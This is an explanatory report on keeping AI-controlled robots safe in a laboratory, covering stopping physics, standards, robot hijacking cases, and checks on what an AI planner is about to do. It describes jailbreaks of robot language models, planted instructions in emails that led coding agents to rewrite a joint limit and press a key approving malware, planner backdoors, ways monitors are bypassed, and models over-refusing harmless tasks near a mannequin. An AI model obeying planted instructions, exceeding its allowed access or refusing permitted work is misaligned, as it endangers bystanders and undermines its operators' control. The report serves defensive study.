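Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The robot uses AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, calls this a "complex safe motion system" that responds differently to different kinds of human presence (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

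A protective function that relies on a model to recognise people in camera images cannot be tested as thoroughly as one that only compares two speeds. Agility Robotics acknowledges this problem and wants to measure how often such models fail, detect failures as they happen and watch for a decline in performance after deployment. A laser scanner that treats every object as a person avoids the problem, but it also stops the robot for objects such as chairs.

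### When a stop is still possible

Reachability analysis determines the last moment at which the decision module in a Simplex design can act. It starts from the states that the machine must never enter and works backwards to find every state from which the machine can no longer avoid them. From any other state, a stop is still possible.

Suppose the example machine walks straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed, a its maximum braking, t_r its reaction time and m the gap it has to leave. The robot can still stop in time if

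d ≥ m + v × t_r + v²/2a

This example assumes braking of 2 m/s², a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a gap of 0.5 m between the stopped robot and the wall. At its full speed of 2 m/s, the robot has to begin its stop at least 0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.9 m from the wall. At 1 m/s, the minimum distance is 0.95 m. If the gap has to leave room for the 1.32 m robot to fall forward after it stops, the minimum at full speed rises to 2.7 m.

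A decision module could let the AI model do as it likes until the robot reached that line and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function, a method that Aaron Ames and colleagues put into its current form in the 2010s, slows the robot more gradually. The engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

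dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge h must not fall at all. If α(h) = k × h for some positive constant k, then h can never drop below h(0) × e^(−kt), which is always positive. A machine that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided it can always carry out a command that satisfies the condition.

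For the robot and the wall, start with h = d − 0.5 and ignore the reaction time. The distance shrinks at the walking speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ k × (d − 0.5)

With k = 1 per second, the rule permits 4.5 m/s at a distance of 5 m, which doesn't restrict a robot walking at 2 m/s. It starts to slow the robot at 2.5 m, and permits 1 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. If the AI model requests 2 m/s throughout, the software passes on the requested speed or the permitted speed, whichever is lower. For a machine with many joints, an optimiser searches for the permitted command closest to the requested one.

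A larger k lets the robot walk fast for longer, but it may require harder braking than the robot can manage. At k = 1 the rule requires braking of at most 2 m/s², which is the robot's maximum. At k = 5 the rule doesn't restrict the robot until it is 0.9 m from the wall. The robot needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. This happens because the formula assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly.

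Including the braking distance in the barrier removes this error:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/2a

Now h is zero exactly where reachability analysis puts the last chance to stop, again without reaction time. If u is the robot's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ a × (k × h/v − 1)

With k = 1, a robot that is 3.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still moving at 2 m/s at 2.5 m, it must decelerate at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1.5 m it must brake fully.

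A whole humanoid is far harder to analyse. Even the 23-joint version of the example machine has 46 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, without counting where the robot is in the room. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10⁹² cells, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers therefore analyse a simplified model and add a margin for its errors.

One common model treats a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. To stop in one step, a robot moving at speed v must place its foot v × √(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where z is the height of that centre. For the example machine at 2 m/s, this is 2 × √(0.66/9.81) = 0.52 m, a long stride for a robot 1.32 m tall. At 0.4 m/s it is 10 cm. A low speed limit therefore shortens the stop and also helps the robot stay upright.

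Barriers can also conflict. If a student walks up behind a robot that is facing a wall, one barrier may require the robot to back away from the wall while another requires it to move away from the student, and no command satisfies both. Ma and colleagues make the broader point that actions which are each safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, especially around people. A barrier, like a limit on force or speed, covers only hazards that an engineer has specified in advance, here as a quantity h.

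### Why cutting the power is not enough

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a machine can stop, but someone still has to define what counts as stopped. For a factory arm bolted to the floor, stopping usually means cutting the power, and brakes in the joints then hold the arm still. But a humanoid needs power to stay on its feet, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting it can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard.

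If the example machine were leaning forward five degrees when its motors stopped balancing it, and its joints stayed rigid, it would reach the floor in about 1.1 seconds. A robot without power would probably buckle at the knees instead, but it would still release up to 227 J as it fell. A student standing next to it would have about a second to get clear.

An earlier version of Agility's Digit had a safety controller outside its body, and the robot fell when communication between them failed. Agility moved the controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the actuators keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling over. Digit 5 can also sit down, which reduces the energy a fall would release. If the example machine crouched until its centre of mass was at half its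 standing height, a fall would release about 113 J instead of 227 J.

A controlled stop can fail in a hijacking, though, because the robot needs working balance software to stop without falling, and an attacker who controls that software can prevent the stop. The safety controller then has to cut the power after a fixed delay, and the robot falls. The worst case for a hijacked humanoid with a good safety controller is therefore a short uncontrolled movement followed by a fall. That is far better than two hours of free movement, but the robot's mass and height still affect how much harm it can do.

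The safest way for a robot to stop also depends on what it is holding. If it freezes while holding a pan of hot oil, someone else has to take the pan away. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial automation teams should define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot that loses its authorisation to act responds correctly without creating new problems.

A university laboratory can hang the robot from a gantry, with straps that catch it if it falls. Cutting the power then stops the robot safely, and a switch in the battery cable can do this without any software. However, the robot can only work where the gantry reaches.

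No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 doesn't cover them, and according to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, other standards don't fill that gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't deal with industrial sites.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, would apply to legged, wheeled and other mobile robots that could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which the committee is still reviewing. Once the committee agrees on the text, ISO's wider membership still has to comment and vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. Novanta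 also says the group wants to set safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means.

Even then, the standard may not help the example laboratory. It covers only workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, and it excludes robots in non-industrial settings. It also excludes loads such as acids and bases, which a laboratory robot might well carry. Part 2 is to cover how companies integrate these robots into particular jobs.

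### Whether the limits survive a hijacking

All of these functions help when a machine malfunctions or is misled. They work against a hijacker only if the hijacker cannot change the limit, falsify the measurements or block the stop.

*Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, a 2017 paper from the security firm IOActive, describes an attack on robot arms whose safety limits the attacker could change. Many factories used these arms, made by the Danish company Universal Robots, next to people without fences. The arms' protective functions let installers limit force, momentum, speed and the direction in which a tool pointed, and set up virtual planes that the arm was not allowed to cross.

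An intruder with control of the robot's computer could replace the file that held the settings for all of them. IOActive's researchers did so over the network. They changed the safety limits, disabled the virtual planes and emergency inputs, and moved the arm as they pleased. IOActive cites a Canadian study which found that even the mid-sized model could fracture a skull at low speed, so the safety of people near a strong arm depends on how well the file containing its limits is protected.

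IOActive had told the maker about the flaws in January 2017. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reports that an update in May did not fix them, although the company said it was aware of the findings. The attack was part of a larger project in which IOActive examined robots from six vendors and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*.

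In the same year, an attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed that intruders can also get into separate hardware. The plant used Triconex safety controllers from Schneider Electric, which are independent of the ordinary control system and shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. Attackers installed malicious software, later named Triton, on some of these controllers. This would have let them shut down the plant at will or stop the controllers from reacting to a real emergency.

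The controllers instead detected a fault and shut down the process, which led to the discovery of the attack. They also had a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program. It would probably have stopped the attack, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Neither the shutdown nor the switch depended on secrecy. A humanoid's designers can copy the key switch, but they can't rely on an automatic shutdown in the same way, because it may make the robot fall.

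Robot makers have been slow to learn from these cases. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (IOActive, 2026) describes tests of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI agent guided by humans, and given only the product names and access to the machines, found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 m away. An outsider could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was working, another case in which turning a machine off is dangerous. None of the three products had the basic controls that IOActive recommended in 2017. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

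The Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another let an intruder join an operator's session unnoticed. The third let an intruder disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

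The emergency stop in this app shares a network with the commands it is supposed to override. An intruder could therefore stop the robot at a bad moment and probably also keep the operator from stopping it through the app. INCIBE does not say whether the robot has a separate physical stop that would still work.

INCIBE reported no fix in July, and the advisory still said there was none on 4 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already covered three other serious flaws in the robot in October 2025, one of them critical.

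Many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports the first results from a database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of 255 records of robot flaws, only 127 (about 50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Some of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have fixes that nobody has recorded, but a laboratory cannot count on receiving a patch.

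### Which limits hold

To keep working after a hijacking, a protective function needs its own sensors, its own copy of the limit and its own way to stop the motors. In the example of the robot approaching the wall, if the protective function gets its distance from the main computer, an attacker can report that the wall is 5 m away until the robot hits it. Overstating the distance by just over half a metre is enough to use up the whole gap. Most control barrier functions run as software on a robot's ordinary computers, so they restrain a misled machine well but offer little protection against an attacker who controls those computers.

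How well a limit protects also depends on where it is stored. An attacker who controls the computer that holds a configuration file can rewrite the file, and an AI agent with a command line may be able to alter a joint limit in it without any attacker. A firmware cap, which is a limit inside a motor controller's program, is harder to reach, but the attacker can remove it if the controller accepts new firmware from the main computer. The G1's motion computer is closed to customers, but the security researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of it over Bluetooth, so limits stored there are also within an attacker's reach. A safety controller with its own sensors, a wired stop and a key switch that blocks changes is much harder to defeat from a distance.

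Until the laboratory confirms that the example machine has such a controller, it should assume that only the limits in the first two rows of the table would hold against a hijacker. In the table, "motor rating" means the most torque and speed the motor and battery can physically produce, which may briefly exceed the advertised figures.

| Limit | Malfunctioning machine | Misled machine | Hijacked machine |
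|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Motor rating | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Separate safety controller | Holds unless the controller or its sensors fail | Holds | Holds only if the attacker cannot change its program, settings or sensor readings, or block its stop |
| Firmware cap in the motor controller | Holds unless that controller fails | Holds unless the AI can install firmware | Fails if the attacker can replace the firmware |
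| Configuration file | Holds only while the software that applies it works | Holds unless the AI can edit the file | Fails |
| Refusal by the AI model | No protection, because the fault can bypass the model | Unreliable, because the model itself has made the error | Fails, because the attacker can bypass the model |

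## Checking what the AI is about to do

A robot can obey every limit on force, speed and distance and still cause an electrical fire. Suppose the example machine carries a full cup of milk across the laboratory at 0.4 m/s, gripping it gently and staying well away from every student, but its route passes over a power strip. Neither its weak arms nor a safety controller will prevent a spill, and a barrier function will prevent one only if an engineer has programmed in that hazard.

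Some part of the system has to judge what a movement would do in the room the robot is in. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water. It is fine to pour it into a mug but not onto someone's hand, although the arm may move in almost the same way.

The purpose of a task can matter too. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave a robot-control model simulated kitchen tasks with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The model completed at least 95% of the runs when the reason was harmful and 97% when it was harmless.

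A locked door holds a robot whatever it plans, so it is literally wrong to say, as a researcher does in Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine that invents its plans as it goes. But the door doesn't protect the cups, laptops and students in the room where the laboratory's robot is meant to work.

### Why refusal training is not enough

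AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training carries over poorly to robots. In 2024, Pappas and his colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that make a robot's language model take harmful actions. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that within days RoboPAIR reached a 100% success rate against three systems, including a Unitree robot dog and a self-driving simulator.

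Newer models often comply without any such attack. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models the same harmful tasks as text requests and as robot instructions. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the instructions when controlling a simulated robot.

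The results on a physical robot were similar. Six models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they chose positions for the gripper, and three of them refused 41% of 252 trials in which they set joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but refused none of its physical trials.

Sometimes the models didn't recognise the object. In other cases they recognised it but didn't work out what would happen. The models complied with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion in any of them, although the same models cite these dangers in text. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started, which suggests that the models rarely check for hazards again once the robot is moving.

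Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tried a simple remedy, which was to ask the model whether it would carry out an instruction. GPT-6 Astra, controlling a cheap robot arm, had attempted all 15 harmful household trials, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and completed four. When Grover showed it the opening camera images from those trials and asked the question, it declined all 15. It also accepted all 15 harmless requests. The sample is small and Grover didn't run the check on a moving robot, but the results suggest that the model could recognise the hazards and that the control loop never prompted it to look for them.

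### RoboRisk

Checking the instruction alone cannot catch a harmless request that the robot carries out dangerously. RoboRisk (Zhu et al., November 2026) tests for this and three other problems, in addition to harmful requests. It has 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a physical one.

| What the robot has to do | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful task | 29 | 3 | The user asks it to put a phone in water |
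| Find a safe way to do a harmless task | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies between a cup and its coaster |
| Respond to a new hazard | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket meant for a dumbbell |
| Ignore a planted instruction | 12 | 2 | A note asks it to put a power bank in water |
| Remember an earlier hazard | 15 | 2 | The user asks for a pan that has just been heated |

Zhu and colleagues define harm broadly. Carrying an open drink over a laptop counts even if nothing spills, and so does picking up the phone in the first example, even if the robot then stops. Human reviewers judged every run. The physical tests used silicone knives, unpowered phones and a mannequin. The harm rates therefore include actual damage, such as hitting the table, and many actions that would probably have caused damage without intervention.

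The range of 9% to 77% combines results from simulated and physical runs. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 9%, over 276 simulated runs, three for each task. Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77%, causing harm in 10 of its 13 physical runs. Gemini caused harm in two of its 13 physical runs, or 15%.

The leading models did worst when they had to find a safe way to do a harmless task. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 32% of those simulated runs, compared with 11% overall, and GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 52%. Grover's question wouldn't help here, because the request itself, such as putting a cup on a coaster, is harmless. Memory failures were rare among these models, although Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy.

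On the physical robot, most models were too cautious around people. Two tasks required the arm to move a knife or cleaver near a mannequin's hand, and every model except Grok refused both without moving. When the experimenters replaced the mannequin's arm with an object such as a phone, the same models started at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules cause the refusals. A robot this cautious might cause little harm in a laboratory full of students, but it might not get much done there either.

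### Permission for one step at a time

Zhu and colleagues also built LEASH, a layer of software between the robot and the AI model that plans its task. The planner has no standing permission to move anything. LEASH grants permission for one task, one action or one irreversible step at a time, and each permission expires when that task, action or step is over.

Three checks, called gates, decide whether to grant it. Each gate sends the camera images, the user's instruction, recent actions and 13 written safety rules to a small, fast AI model called Jev. Jev returns a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the gate allows the step if

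s > τ

where τ is 0.5 for tasks and actions and 0.3 for irreversible steps. The threshold is thus lowest for the steps that nobody can undo.

If a student asks the example machine to fetch the cup, the task gate checks the request before planning starts and should approve it. The planner then proposes a route, and the action gate should reject one that passes over the power strip. Before the hand opens, the last gate, called the commit gate, checks the bench again, because someone may have put a laptop there in the meantime. Only the task gate can end the task. If either of the other gates rejects a proposal, the decision goes back to the planner, which is slower than Jev but reasons better.

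LEASH reduced harm for every model that Zhu and colleagues tested with it:

| Model | Simulated harm without LEASH | Simulated harm with LEASH | Physical harm without LEASH | Physical harm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 runs | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
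| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The zeros in the last column are limited evidence of safety, because a robot that caused harm in a fifth of its tasks would still have about a 5% chance of going 13 runs without causing any. The four models that caused no physical harm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely, but didn't complete the two near the mannequin's hand. Nobody has yet shown that LEASH makes these models both safe and useful next to a person.

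The checks add little time or expense. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the average simulated run took 249 seconds with LEASH and 245 without it, and the gates accounted for about half a cent of a run's 79-cent total cost. LEASH also caused some loss of useful work. In the memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success fell from 67% to 49%.

Most of the remaining harm came from weaker planners. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna often ignored the safety rules and moved the arm erratically, and checking what an action means does little to prevent that. Gemini also sometimes ignored the rules. In the simulated tasks with a new hazard, its harm rate was 20% with LEASH and 18% without it.

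The gates also depend on a good planner. In simulation, Jev blocked only about half of the harmful tasks, and the planners GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. With those two planners, at most two of the 846 or more labelled approvals at each gate were unsafe. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the gates. With LEASH, the planner also receives the 13 safety rules, which it doesn't have in the baseline runs. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules without the gates, because testing each component separately would have taken thousands more runs. A laboratory might get a good part of the benefit just by adding the rules to the planner's instructions.

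### Agents with a command line and an arm

LEASH supervises a planner that can only move an arm, but a coding agent connected to an arm can also read email, edit files and run programs. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) tested three models with these abilities on a set of 36 tasks called ArmedAgent. In some tasks a normally harmless request was dangerous in that scene, in others the user wanted to cause harm, and in the rest a third party had planted an instruction in something the agent had to read.

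The agents reached an unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% of episodes and never refused or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort, apparently because it completed more of the harmful tasks.

These percentages match a single run of each of 35 or 36 tasks, so the difference between 72% and 94% is only about seven tasks. The researchers ran five tasks on a physical arm, once each, and all five ended badly. The arm rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue, poured water over another, and drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard. Those trials show that the failures can happen on real hardware, but not how often. The outcomes counted as unsafe also vary greatly in severity, from writing profanity on a whiteboard to pouring water over a memory module.

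Planted instructions worked in 82% to 91% of the relevant ArmedAgent episodes but almost never in RoboRisk. One likely reason is that RoboRisk mostly put them in notes and labels lying near the objects, while ArmedAgent put them in emails, software updates and the output of the robot's own driver, which the agent had to read to do its job. The two studies also used different software to run the models, so they don't show that email is always the more dangerous route.

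Two of the ArmedAgent attacks had effects beyond the arm's own movements. In one, an email gave a false limit for a joint, and the agent changed the limit in the robot's configuration file from 320 degrees to 40. The new limit applied to every later session, so stopping the robot would not have undone the damage. In the blast radius B(c, T), the configuration file is one of the things the AI model can affect, and an altered file can cause harm long after T.

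This change only made the arm less useful, but an agent that can lower a limit can probably raise one too. The laboratory can prevent both by giving the agent read-only access to the file.

In the other attack, a planted email led the agent to press a key on a computer's keyboard with the robot's hand. The key press approved the installation of malicious software, which the agent's own software would have required the user to confirm. A firewall between the robot and a computer on the bench would not stop such a key press, nor would disconnecting the computer from the network. B therefore includes every unlocked keyboard, touchscreen and switch that the example machine can reach. Locking the screens when nobody is using them removes many of these with little effort.

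### A backdoor in the planner

An attacker can also tamper with the model before the laboratory installs it. At IROS, a large robotics conference, researchers from Binghamton University presented a robot whose planning model contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that the robot was supposed to cut an apple, but cut at a replica of a human hand when the request contained the trigger.

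The researchers had compromised the model themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that ordinary robots contain such triggers. But many robot makers use models that someone else trained, and those could have been compromised too. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that a model with a backdoor may behave normally in routine tests. Asking the planner to check its own instructions, as Grover did, may not help either, because the same backdoor could affect its answer.

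In *PROTEA*, the Binghamton group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second AI model to judge the plan. They designed it for plans that hide harm across many ordinary steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated chores and then serve coffee in the same cup. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then goes through the plan step by step, recording what has happened to each remaining object.

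Altaweel and colleagues wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into household plans to test the judge. They measured recall, the share of harmful plans that it flagged, and precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful. Judging plans step by step improved the recall of three models that had missed many harmful plans when they read each plan whole.

For the three models that were already good at the task, it mostly added false alarms:

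| Judge | Precision, whole plan at once | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan at once | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

With Grok-3-mini, almost a third of PROTEA's alarms were false. The judges flagged steps such as walking towards a bin before anything had gone wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A bigger problem is that PROTEA assumes a trustworthy judge. If the laboratory gets the planner and the judge from the same supplier, both may have the same backdoor.

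### When a check is wrong, late or bypassed

No published check catches everything. Karne and Balaji tested three widely available filters that read the user's request. The filters flagged at least 92% of requests that bluntly stated a harmful purpose, but at most 6% of requests that only implied one. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82% of those implied requests.

Predicting the result of an action seems to work better than reading the request. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a system that generates a short video of what each planned movement would do and replaces the movement with a small retreat if the result looks hazardous. The system reduced the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success.

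Attackers can also target the check. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* cites tests in which misleading signs weakened every safety filter. *STAGE* (2026) warns that its checks can create false confidence, because an agent that passes them may still behave unsafely if it misperceives the scene or its low-level control fails.

Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds to answer, so even a correct decision can come too late. A student walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in two seconds, so the action gate may approve a movement based on an image that is already out of date. It also doesn't check again once a movement has begun, and the commit gate covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

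Tests that pause the simulated world while the model thinks hide this problem. In one test described in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, letting the world keep moving left task completion about the same but multiplied collisions by about 12. The share of tasks completed without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. A robot near people therefore still needs a fast monitor for speed and distance, however well it judges meaning.

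A check can approve a harmful action by mistake, so that action remains in B(c, T). The laboratory can remove it only with a limit that always holds, such as keeping liquids away from the power strip.

None of these checks helps once an attacker can command the motors directly. The gates in LEASH are part of the software that passes the planner's commands to the robot, which such an attacker can bypass. Liu and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on defences at the level of actions and their execution, and have given much less attention to the networks and software that carry commands between components.

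In principle, engineers could put the gates in a separate safety controller that cuts power to the motors unless it has approved the action. But the controller would then need cameras and a large AI model, which would make it too complex to test thoroughly. The controller would also have to keep a humanoid balanced while waiting for an answer.

Supporters of action checks can accept all of this and still argue that a misled machine needs them. The robot that carried milk over a power strip did so because its model chose a bad route, not because anyone had hacked it. The laboratory cannot foresee every combination of objects that students will leave on the benches.

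This is a good reason to use the checks, provided that they can only forbid actions and never relax another limit. If a check then wrongly approves a movement, the same limits on force, speed and space still apply. The laboratory should calculate the worst harm, H(c, T), as if the check approved everything, and rely on the check only to make accidents rarer.

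## Finding every sensor, motor, radio and debug port

Analysts can calculate the worst harm H(c, T) only for components they know exist. If the example machine contained an unnoticed cellular modem, data could still enter and leave through it even if the laboratory blocked all the machine's traffic at the university's firewall. An unnoticed debug port could let an intruder rewrite the limits in a safety controller or skip the checks on each action.

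An inventory should grade the evidence for each part it lists. A part is *present* if it exists in the machine, *powered* if it is switched on, *reachable* if someone outside the machine can exchange data with it, and *used* if data or commands have passed through it outside a test. The grades matter because a radio on a circuit board may have no power, antenna or SIM card. A part that is only present still belongs in B(c, T) if an intruder on the main computer could switch it on.

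### Building the list

*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) sorts its checks into four layers. The physical layer covers ports and components. The network layer covers connections inside the robot and to the outside. The firmware layer covers the operating system and the software that the robot's programs use to communicate with each other. The application layer covers accounts, stored data, third-party software and any phone app or website that controls the robot. Every check has an objective, a reason and a method.

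Under the framework, the internal network should have the same security as the external one. Robot makers often protect only the external connection, so anyone who plugs into an internal port can send commands to everything behind it.

The easiest step is to read the maker's specifications, manuals and developer documentation, and to ask the maker about anything they leave out. Radio certification filings are a useful check on the answers. In the United States, most products with a radio need approval from the Federal Communications Commission, and anyone can use the number on the label to find public test reports, which give the frequencies and often include photographs of the inside. A ready-made radio module may have its own number and filing. In the European Union, the instructions must state the frequency bands and the maximum transmitting power. A filing is good evidence that a radio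 is present, but it can't rule out others, because the robot in the laboratory may differ from the sample the maker submitted.

The laboratory should also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists programs and libraries with their versions, and a hardware bill of materials, which lists chips and modules. Few buyers of a single robot will get a full hardware bill, so someone usually has to open the machine.

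In a teardown, a technician first looks for ports on the outside, then opens the unlocked covers, then the locked ones. The framework includes checking whether the ventilation holes are wide enough to reach a port through. The technician photographs both sides of each board, looks up the chip markings and follows every antenna cable to its radio. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches identified the main processor, its memory and storage, and a combined Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module on one board in the chest. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also reports exposed debug connectors and bare contacts where an engineer could attach another connector. The battery pack and charger contain electronics too, but opening a lithium battery is dangerous, so an X-ray is the better way to look inside.

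A radio survey finds transmitters that the teardown missed. The technician uses a spectrum analyser, which shows the signal strength at each frequency, to measure the empty room. They then repeat the measurement with the robot in each of five states: switched off with its battery in, on standby, starting up, walking and charging. It helps to do this where there are few other radio signals. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, by the Oslo transport operator Ruter, describes testing two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from the outside.

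The length of the survey matters as much as the equipment. If a hidden radio transmits at random moments, on average λ times a day, the chance that a survey lasting t days misses it is

P(miss) = e^(−λt)

An eight-hour survey has a 72% chance of missing a radio that transmits at random times, once a day on average. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three days. No survey, however long, will detect a radio that only receives.

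Next, the technician connects to each of the robot's networks, lists every program that accepts connections and compares the list with the manual. This finds only programs that are running at the time. Mayoral-Vilches counted 26 services on the G1, including three that start only on demand and one that is disabled. The technician therefore also needs a list of the software stored on the robot. An update can change both lists.

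The last step is to record outgoing traffic, starting before the robot is switched on, because the G1 connects to external servers within five seconds of starting up. The recording should include some failures as well as normal work, because the Hookii lawnmower, one of the consumer robots discussed below, saves camera images when its navigation goes wrong. A recorder on the laboratory's network does not capture data that a robot sends over its own mobile connection, which is one reason to do the radio survey as well.

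### Sample rows for the example machine

| Part | Documented? | What it senses, moves or sends | Who can reach it | How to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Yes | Images and distances | Programs on the robot, and listeners on its local network | Cover the lens or unplug the camera |
| Microphones | Yes, but the number is disputed | Speech in the room | Programs on the robot, and listeners on its local network | Unplug them |
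| Knee motor | Yes | Up to 120 N·m at the joint | The motion computer | Cut battery power, with the robot on a gantry |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module | Yes | Commands in, data out | Anyone in radio range | Remove the module or shield the room |
| Debug connectors | Found in an audit | Deep access to the main computer | Anyone who opens the chest | Lock and seal the chest cover |
| Telemetry program | Found in an audit | Reports on the robot's condition | Unitree's servers | Block its connections at the firewall |
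| Update program | Yes | New software for the robot | Whoever controls the update service | Block it, and lose security fixes |
| Satellite positioning receiver | Unclear | The robot's location | Unknown | Find out first whether it exists |

The laboratory has to check the actual machine because the sources disagree about parts such as the microphones and the satellite receiver. Unitree lists four microphones, while the shorter G1 paper lists two. That paper also lists a satellite receiver, but the labelled photograph of the main board doesn't show one. The robot's software has a data channel for satellite positions, which could be left over from code that Unitree shares between models.

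The last column should distinguish parts the laboratory has physically disconnected from parts it has switched off in software. On the G1, a supervising program restarts the telemetry program whenever someone stops it, and the file containing the server addresses is encrypted, so an owner has to block the connection outside the robot. Even when a software setting works, an intruder on the Wi-Fi network can reverse it, but can't reconnect an unplugged microphone.

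### What the G1 sends home

Mayoral-Vilches writes in a summary of the G1 audit that the robot sends audio, visual, spatial and actuator data to external servers. The messages captured in the audit support a narrower claim. For ten minutes on 9 September 2025, a probe on the robot read its outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, joint positions and temperatures, the robot's orientation, a list of running services, and processor and memory use. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kB every 300 seconds.

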